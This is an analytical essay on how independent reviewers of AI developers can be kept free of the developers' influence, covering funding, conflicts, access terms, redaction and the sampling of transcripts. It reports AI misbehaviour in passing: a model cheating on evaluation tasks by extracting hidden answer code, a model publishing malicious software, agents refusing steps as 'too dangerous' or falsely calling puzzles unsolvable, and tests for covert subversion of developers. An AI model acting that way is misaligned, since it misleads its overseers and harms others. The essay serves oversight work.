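New reviewers need time to learn how a company works, and long-serving ones may start to think like its staff. Between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its list of publications, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, tested the company's monitoring systems and evaluated Claude Opus 5.5. METR must by now understand Anthropic far better than a newcomer would, which makes it both more useful and more likely to share the company's assumptions.

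Bank supervisors deal with this by rotating their examiners, and financial auditing has a similar practice. US rules require the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, but the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, testified in favour of rotating the firms too, but Congress did not require it.

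Too few organisations review AI to rotate them often, but individual panel members could rotate. Each could serve a single term of perhaps three years, with terms ending at different times so that the panel keeps some experienced members. With no chance of reappointment, members would not have to please anyone to win it. They could still hope for a job at the developer afterwards, so they should have to observe a waiting period before accepting one.

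### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control in India. In Gujarat, a 1996 court order required heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

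The system had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Still, everyone involved considered the results unreliable. Factories that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

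*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees ($900) that covered the cost of the work and a small profit. Independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000,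 so the average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

To measure false reporting, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories under the old system. The results given here are for airborne particles, one of the main pollutants. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| Readings just below the limit | Factory hires the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
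| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution violations under the new terms. Their findings varied with who had hired them, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

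Duflo and colleagues also found that factories' average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary between factories.) Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings under the old system. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap those readings, although they had good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

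This pattern makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of the factories. Honest audits might have changed much less under a regulator that never acted on them.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that they helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient even with a fixed fee, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

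### What could carry over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs at most $600,000, so auditing five developers once would cost at most $3 million. Developers could pay into the pool in proportion to their revenue or spending on computing power, and someone else could hire the reviewers. Anthropic already favours pooled or government funding in the long term, so at least one developer might not object.

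A fixed fee is harder to set for an AI investigation than for a pollution audit. An audit involves the same few measurements each time, but nobody knows at the start of an AI investigation how many transcripts will matter. A fixed fee would also tempt reviewers to stop early. The pool could instead pay a daily rate and decide on extensions without asking the developer.

A second team could check some of the panel's work by classifying a random sample of the same transcripts and comparing the results, much as regulators inspect financial auditors' files. Judgements about whether a risk is acceptable can't be checked against a measurement, so paying reviewers to match a second opinion on them would only reward agreement.

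Random assignment is the part of the Gujarat experiment that AI review can't yet copy properly. Gujarat had 42 certified audit firms in the first year, and any of them could do the work. If an AI pool contained only four organisations, one might have a commercial tie, another might lack security staff and a third might be busy, leaving only one to choose. Drawing individuals would be more practical. An appointing body that listed 30 qualified security researchers might still have 15 after removing those with conflicts, which is enough for a lottery. It could fill one or two seats by lottery at first and choose the other members itself.

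We can infer little about AI from the size of the Gujarat effect, because auditors under the old system there were close to simply selling certificates, whereas METR and its peers do real work. But Gujarat already had auditor qualifications, term limits and the threat of losing certification, and the experiment shows that these safeguards can fail when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

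The open letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not an ordinary fee from the developer. This is a weakness because an auditor paid an ordinary fee can still expect to lose the client after a bad report, even if the contract doesn't tie payment to the findings. The letter describes its conditions as a minimum, and a stricter version would also stop the developer from choosing the evaluator.

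### Where the money comes from in 2026

METR avoids the problem by refusing payment from AI companies. It also says it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't depend financially on any single developer's goodwill.

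METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and developers charge by the token. Free tokens for testing are hard to object to, since nobody can test a model without running it. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, so a developer that withdrew them after a critical report would slow work unrelated to the review. Developers could reduce this risk by committing to a fixed allowance for the whole term, whatever the reviewer finds.

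Donations also create ties. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. The criticism has some basis in METR's list of supporters, which includes Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led that investment round. These ties are much weaker than a fee from Anthropic. Both men have supported many AI safety projects, and METR has many other donors. But readers of METR's reports on Anthropic would reasonably want to know about these ties.

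Accenture's position is closer to the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose it and pays it directly. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Together, this is about 28 times METR's new commitments, although it covers a longer period and may not all be spent on reviewing Anthropic. If developers keep spending on this scale, most experienced reviewers could end up in firms that depend on them.

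Accenture's size is an argument in its favour. With about $70 billion in annual revenue, it could lose Anthropic's fee without much trouble, while a small consultancy with one large client could not. But the managers who run the Anthropic work may be less willing to lose the account if their careers depend on it. Accenture also has a partnership to sell Claude, so it has more at stake than the fee. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed most when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

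Reviewers who refuse a fee can still be influenced in other ways. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Who can dismiss a reviewer

A factory in the Gujarat experiment could not dismiss its assigned auditor to get a better report, but an AI developer can dismiss a reviewer because their arrangement is voluntary. The developer can also stop most of a reviewer's work without a formal dismissal by revoking their login.

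Only the body that appoints the panel's members should be able to remove them, and only for causes listed in the panel's charter, such as leaking confidential records, hiding a conflict of interest or failing to do the work. It should publish its reason for any removal and replace the member promptly, so that a developer gains nothing by forcing someone out. A developer could still end a voluntary review altogether, but the charter could at least commit it to announcing that it has done so.

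Funders can also end a reviewer's work. A donor who dislikes METR's conclusions can give the money to someone else, and a government can cut its institute's budget. Multi-year grants help because the donor has to commit the money before seeing the results.

### Friends and former colleagues

Financial conflict-of-interest rules do not cover social ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges argued that shared offices and social ties would disqualify a financial auditor. The comparison is fair, since evaluators themselves have encouraged comparisons with established industries. For example, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports an evaluation field that models itself on larger, well-established industries.

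Financial auditors work in their clients' offices, often for weeks at a time, so the desk space alone would not disqualify anyone, but friendship can. Under US rules, the test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's objectivity. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle two SEC cases about auditors who had become too close to clients. One concerned a partner whose friendship with a client's finance chief involved more than $100,000 of travel and entertainment, and the other concerned a romantic relationship. Gyges is right that the financial rules cover more than money, but these cases were extreme, and regulators do not disqualify an auditor for having once studied with someone at the client.

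METR handles conflicts of interest mainly by disclosing them. It says that it reduces them where possible and discloses any that remain in its reports on companies. Readers can then give a conclusion less weight, although they have to guess how much less. Disclosure works better for a shareholding, which has a definite size, than for social ties and broadly shared views about AI.

The best defence of METR is that most people with the right skills have such ties. Only a few companies have trained frontier models, so anyone who understands that work in detail has probably worked at one of them or with their staff. A large company that rejects one accounting firm can hire another, but a panel that excluded everyone with a friend at Anthropic might lose most of its specialists in model training. Their replacements would be easier for Anthropic to mislead. METR also found weaknesses in Anthropic's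 monitoring, which suggests that its staff are willing to report bad news, though it doesn't show how they would treat a finding that could stop a product.

Shared beliefs could also bias a review against the developer. METR exists to study whether developers are on track to lose control of their systems, and people who join it presumably tend to think this is a serious danger. They might read an ambiguous transcript as a sign of that danger. A friend at the company might instead persuade them that the transcript was harmless, but the two biases won't reliably cancel out.

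The shortage of specialists justifies accepting some ties to the developer for now, but those ties can still do harm. A panel can reduce the risk by requiring that most voting members have no personal connection to the developer, even if the specialists do, and by having an unconnected member reread the evidence behind any conclusion that clears the developer. As more people gain the skills, the appointing body should tighten the rules so that the exception does not become permanent.

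### Screening three candidates

Suppose an appointing body needs three more members for a panel on a security incident at an AI developer. It asks each candidate about shares in the developer, job offers from it, past work there, their employer's business with it, and family or friends on its staff. It excludes anyone with a direct financial interest in the developer, significant business ties to it, or close family on its staff. Former employees may serve after two years away, but may not review their own work. The body publicly records friendships with staff, and members take no part in judging a friend's work.

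| Candidate | Ties | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lena Marsh, security researcher | Left the developer three years ago; still owns $200,000 of its shares | Excluded unless she sells the shares first |
| Tom Adeyemi, audit specialist | His consultancy earns $40 million a year installing the developer's products; he has never worked on that account | Excluded |
| Priya Nair, university statistician | An old friend leads the developer's model training; her laboratory uses free credits from the developer | Accepted with conditions |

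Marsh has been away long enough and did not work on the system involved, so the shares are the only obstacle. She has to sell them before she sees any records, because selling afterwards could be insider trading. If the company is private, she may not find a buyer in time. In that case, the panel could ask her technical questions as an outside adviser, without giving her a vote or access to the full records.

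Adeyemi's employer has a stake in the account and decides whether he is promoted, so he has a conflict of interest even though he has no personal stake and may be honest. Unlike Marsh, he can't remove the conflict by selling something. He could still serve on a panel for another developer if his consultancy doesn't also work for that one.

Nair's friendship goes on the public record, and she takes no part in deciding whether the training team caused the incident. The appointing body also asks the developer to guarantee her laboratory's credits until her term ends. If no other member could judge the training team's statistics, the body would have to find a second statistician for that question.

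## Agreeing scope, access and the right to publish

Before Nair and the rest of her panel can read a transcript, the developer has to agree to give them access. The reviews of 2026 were voluntary, so their terms came from contracts that the developers helped to write. These contracts set which questions the reviewers may ask, what they may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform set of rules to appeal to. Nearly every clause has a legitimate purpose, but a developer could also use it to keep a bad finding from the public.

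### The agreements of 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would assess its systems from inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published. Transluce set out its own terms in some detail. The table compares these terms with those of METR's earlier work that year.

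A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one stage of its training. Reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

| Reviewer and developer | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, February to March | Risks from the developers' own use of AI agents | Their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought; facts about use and monitoring | Developers decided what non-public information METR could disclose |
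| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | What the model can do | The model, with raw chains of thought; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the published text |
| METR at Anthropic, six people, from October | Risks from Anthropic's models | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Model architecture withheld by default |
| Apollo at OpenAI, six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Redaction of confidential evidence; restrictions on using what staff say |
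| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | No published results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
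| Goodfire at OpenAI | Faults that appear during training | Internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### The questions and the period

Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will publish one report on the first claim and another on the rest. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed this design in September, and OpenAI has also argued that the most useful reports specify the claim an evaluation was meant to test.

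A fixed list of claims protects the developer from an open-ended search through its affairs and gives the reviewers specific statements that they can test and may find false. But whoever draws up the list can leave out questions whose answers would be embarrassing. All four of Apollo's claims concern models that secretly work against their developer, so all four could be true even if an agent had done serious damage by mistake. The claims also differ in how hard they are to confirm. A single transcript could refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but no sample of transcripts could prove it.

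METR's agreement with OpenAI limits the review to one training run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can follow up whatever it finds, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It could therefore discover a problem that nobody had thought to make a claim about, but only if the problem shows up in that run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote, which Mother Jones pointed out, that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. Publishing the proposal alongside the agreed scope is probably the simplest check on a scope clause, and in this case readers can roughly compare the two.

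Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't a fourth independent assessment of the company.

The period a review covers matters as much as the questions reviewers ask. A developer has a fair reason to limit that period, since it may have deleted older transcripts under its privacy rules and can't keep engineers permanently available to explain them. But the Anthropic break-ins had gone unnoticed for months when the company looked for them, and a review that covered only records from July onward would have missed them all. If reviewers can't have a long period, they can at least choose the weeks themselves, once it is too late for the developer to tidy up the records.

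### Models, records and searches

The access terms for both Apollo and Transluce use the word "selected". Apollo gets selected models, checkpoints and training data. Transluce gets a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI, and selected alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). It can also read many transcripts from earlier runs and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe enough. Transluce may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

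OpenAI has secrets to protect. A stolen checkpoint would give a rival or a criminal the model, and each extra person with a login makes theft more likely. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, because it poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property. These grounds are sensible but broad, and OpenAI judges whether they apply. Even if everyone acts in good faith, Transluce will learn nothing about the alignment tests that OpenAI didn't pick. An index of all the tests, with their names and dates, would reveal fairly little and let the reviewers choose which ones to examine.

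When Anthropic admitted METR, it defined the access by comparison with its own staff's and then made exceptions. This is better for the reviewer than a list of permitted records, because the developer has to explain what it is withholding. With a list, the reviewer has to know that a record exists before asking for it. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, would strengthen this approach by giving evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, with exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

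An agreement also has to specify who runs the searches. If the developer's engineers do, they can miss the incriminating transcript with a badly worded query, and nobody would know. OpenAI's terms are fairly good on this point. METR would run its own searches and experiments, repeating and changing them as needed, and Transluce can use some of its own tools. OpenAI will supply Transluce's devices and infrastructure, which keeps users' data and the models on OpenAI's machines but presumably also lets OpenAI see what the reviewers are looking for. The contract could forbid the teams under review from looking at the search history, and the reviewers could mix routine queries with the ones they care about.

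### Talking to staff

Employees know things that no log contains, such as which alarms everyone ignores. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She thought that only two of OpenAI's four assessors would be able to talk to employees. None would have access to Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. The company has a reason to limit contact, because an engineer who doesn't know the terms might hand over a customer's data or the design of an unreleased product. But an employee who wants to report something management would rather hide is very unlikely to do so after Apollo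 has told management about the meeting.

Apollo also works under an attestation rule, which Mowshowitz quotes. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an assessor over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for ten days in August. With access to the monitoring records, Apollo could look for a gap and publish any it found. Without access, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI might confirm it, reply that the system was off for ten minutes, or decline to answer. If it declined, Apollo's report could say that the company would not attest to a statement about monitoring.

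The rule protects OpenAI and Apollo from gossip and honest error, since one engineer doesn't speak for the company and may have misheard. It works reasonably well for confirming events, because most leave a record, but badly for confirming the reasons behind them. If a manager read a warning and decided to ignore it, the only evidence may be what people in the room remember, and OpenAI would then decide whether the public hears about it. Asking for an attestation also tells the company that somebody has talked, and if the list of approved contacts is short, the company might soon guess who it was.

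### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees had a recent reason to worry about this. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, six weeks before it announced the assessments. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He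 took this as suggesting that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. A letter by the three, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for that. They also said many OpenAI researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. They declined to give details because, they said, the company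 generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the evidence that would support OpenAI's version is in an internal investigation that only OpenAI can release. A company that has found a leak is entitled to act on it, and is often right not to publish the details of an employee's case. But a company that wanted to punish people for being too frank with reviewers could issue much the same statement. Both versions may be true, if the researchers shared something in good faith that the policy forbade.

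One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That did not happen, at least not in full, as METR was among the four assessors in November. The effect on other staff may last longer. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. This is a second-hand report from someone in a dispute with the company, but people would probably feel much the same after three colleagues lost their jobs, whatever the reason.

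The September letter's request that developers not retaliate covers embedded evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. A written agreement could fill this gap by specifying what staff may tell the reviewers and protecting anyone who keeps to it from discipline. Such a rule would also have helped OpenAI, because if Korbak had broken it, the company could have cited the clause without revealing any secret.

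### Redaction and the right to publish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows what can happen when the publication terms are loose. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
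|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the general trend in AI, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It was also somewhat reassured by internal incidents that OpenAI had told it about, reasoning that if the company's monitoring caught these, it would probably catch worse behaviour too.

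Much of the verdict therefore depended on what OpenAI had chosen to share. METR had also signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. According to METR, both sides informally understood that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, not approving conclusions about safety, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

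There is no reason to doubt METR's account, but a developer's right to block reports can make the published ones misleading as a group, even when each is accurate. If four out of ten reviews find a serious problem and the developers block three of those four, the public sees seven reports, six of them favourable. Readers may then think that one review in seven finds a serious problem, when the true figure is four in ten. If the reviewers can announce that a developer has blocked a report, readers at least know that three are missing.

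The November agreements improve on this by putting more of the terms in writing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Transluce has editorial control of its report, and OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information". That last phrase is a weakness because almost everything an embedded reviewer learns is non-public.

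The September letter would allow redaction only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety. It would also put a time limit on the process. The time limit matters because a developer that delays a report until a product has been on sale for three months gets most of the benefit of suppressing it.

Transluce's agreement has the strictest publication clause of the year, which bars it from publishing results on internal-only models. OpenAI has an understandable interest in this, because rivals could learn from results on an unreleased model how good it is and perhaps when to expect it. But internal models are often the newest, and as Apollo has argued, some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using them itself. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers in a way that OpenAI's evaluations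 missed, it could not include this in its public report, even though it would be one of the most important things it could find. Transluce could reduce the loss by looking for the same fault in a released model. A compromise might allow the reviewers to publish the finding without naming the model or giving its scores, or after a fixed delay.

Redaction can also be less harmful when an outsider has seen what the developer removed. For its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR read a version that included five passages missing from the public one. It also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still can't see the missing passages, but METR has checked them and tried to mark which conclusions readers have to take on trust.

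### Reporting refusals and settling disputes

Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This may be the most valuable clause in any of the agreements, because it covers all the others. A developer can still refuse a request, but the reviewer will disclose the refusal.

Developers have a legitimate worry that readers will take every refusal to share records as an admission of wrongdoing, which it often isn't. Refusing to share model architecture reveals nothing if the company never shares it with anyone, but withholding monitoring records for August after sharing every other month suggests a problem specific to August. A count of refusals would treat these cases the same, so reviewers need to be able to report what kind of record they asked for and what reason the company gave for refusing. Listing routine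 exclusions in the agreement at the start makes unusual refusals easier to spot.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that Transluce describes as providing independent oversight. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee receives the full, unredacted findings, including whatever Transluce learns about internal-only models. Transluce therefore seems to have obtained the prompt and unfiltered communication with company boards requested in the September letter.

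The arrangement lets a company settle a dispute over a trade secret without showing the secret to an outsider, but everyone who can decide the dispute belongs to OpenAI or its foundation. The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to the same committee, among other bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, and the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. The committee may have done much in private. A reviewer who loses before the committee can only object in the report or withdraw from the review. An outside arbiter bound by confidentiality, with perhaps two weeks to decide, would give the reviewer a better option, but none of the published OpenAI terms provides for one.

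### The AEF-1 standard

Readers need reviewers to disclose the terms behind a report in a consistent way. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* describes as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. Evaluators use it to report the conditions they worked under, such as whether the developer had organisational or financial control over them. METR was an early user, applying it in its risk report on four developers, and Transluce will apply it to the OpenAI pilot.

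Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of the checklist's conditions in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* and finds many gaps in them. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that the checklist for METR's assessment of Anthropic that November recorded "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

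Bak-Coleman is right about the question, and it would be easy to fix. But his source for the job talks appears to be METR's own disclosures in the same assessment. AEF-1 also has a general condition that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, and METR seems to have met it where the specific question failed. That safeguard is weak because it depends on the evaluator's conscience. In another of his examples, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's report on four developers, including OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention this.

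Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue its work. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire may also have a reason to favor OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

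The objection about future access would be the hardest to answer with a better checklist. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not yet finalised the terms. Transluce will therefore write its first report while hoping for broader access from the company it is writing about. It has disclosed this, which is presumably in line with AEF-1, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. OpenAI could remove most of that incentive by signing the second agreement before it sees the first report.

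Transluce also founded and chairs the forum that wrote the standard. It makes sense for evaluators to help write the rules, because they know especially well what developers try to hide. But they are less well placed to write the rules on their own conflicts of interest, which are the rules Bak-Coleman finds weakest.

### What Altman promised

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The November agreements provide less than that, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx asked people to imagine an employee who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with colleagues on an approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate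 and had given each of them different terms. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this at all, voluntarily and with credible partners. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish best practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for testing its safety claims. This access is deeper than METR had in June, when it reached GPT-5.6 Sol only through an outside connection and could not examine how OpenAI had trained it.

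The reply about standards is true in the narrow sense that no regulator or industry body had set binding rules for reviewers who work inside a developer. But OpenAI had plenty of published material to draw on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it belongs to, had published guidance on third-party assessments in 2025. AEF-1 was almost a year old, and the September letter, Apollo's principles and METR's proposal had all appeared within the previous two months.

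The reply also doesn't address the complaint. Altman himself had named employee-like access as the standard, and OpenAI doesn't need an industry body to find out what its employees can see. The company could have argued that such access was unsafe, or that it needed more time to arrange it. Either argument might be correct, and either would have given the assessors a definite position to hold the company to when they negotiate the next round of access in 2027.

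## Reading more records than people can read

Even when a developer gives its reviewers every record they ask for, they almost never have enough time to read them all. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in the run in which it published malicious software on the open internet. At ten seconds per action, one person would need more than five hours to read that transcript, and Anthropic had 141,006 runs to check.

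When there are too many records to read, reviewers can combine random samples with a targeted search. They first define the whole set of records and write rules for what counts as a finding. They read a random sample to learn what is common, and search for things too rare to turn up in that sample. People read every record the search flags, plus a random sample of those it did not flag, to estimate how many cases it missed.

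### Deciding what to count

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Most of the team work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In their worked example, they analyse 1,247 transcripts of agents attempting security puzzles, after removing empty and incomplete runs.

Removing incomplete runs makes sense when measuring how well a model performs, but it could be a serious mistake when searching for misbehaviour. The Mythos 5 run ended because the session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. A filter that kept only completed runs might have discarded the transcript that worried Anthropic most.

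Reviewers also need a count of the records from a source other than the transcript store. If the system that launches tests shows 150,000 runs and the store holds 141,000 transcripts, they know to ask about the other 9,000.

Reviewers usually change the rules once they see real cases. Dubois and colleagues read low-scoring transcripts to find out why a model was doing unexpectedly badly at the puzzles, and found that the agent was declining some steps as "too dangerous". They defined four categories, from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal. Later they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of indirect refusal. Revisions like this are fine as long as the reviewers relabel every record under the final rule, so that a transcript's label doesn't depend on when somebody read it.

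The rule reviewers use to score records can affect the result more than the number of records they read. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Excluding such attempts was not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

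Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the task's rules, while counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model could do for someone who didn't care about those rules. Because each scoring rule measures something different, reading more records would not make the three figures agree, and anyone who sees only one needs to know which scoring rule produced it.

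### What a random sample can show

Random samples work well for measuring how often common things happen. If 5% of transcripts contain a false statement to the user, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 such transcripts, enough to estimate the rate fairly well. Samples are much worse for showing that something hardly ever happens.

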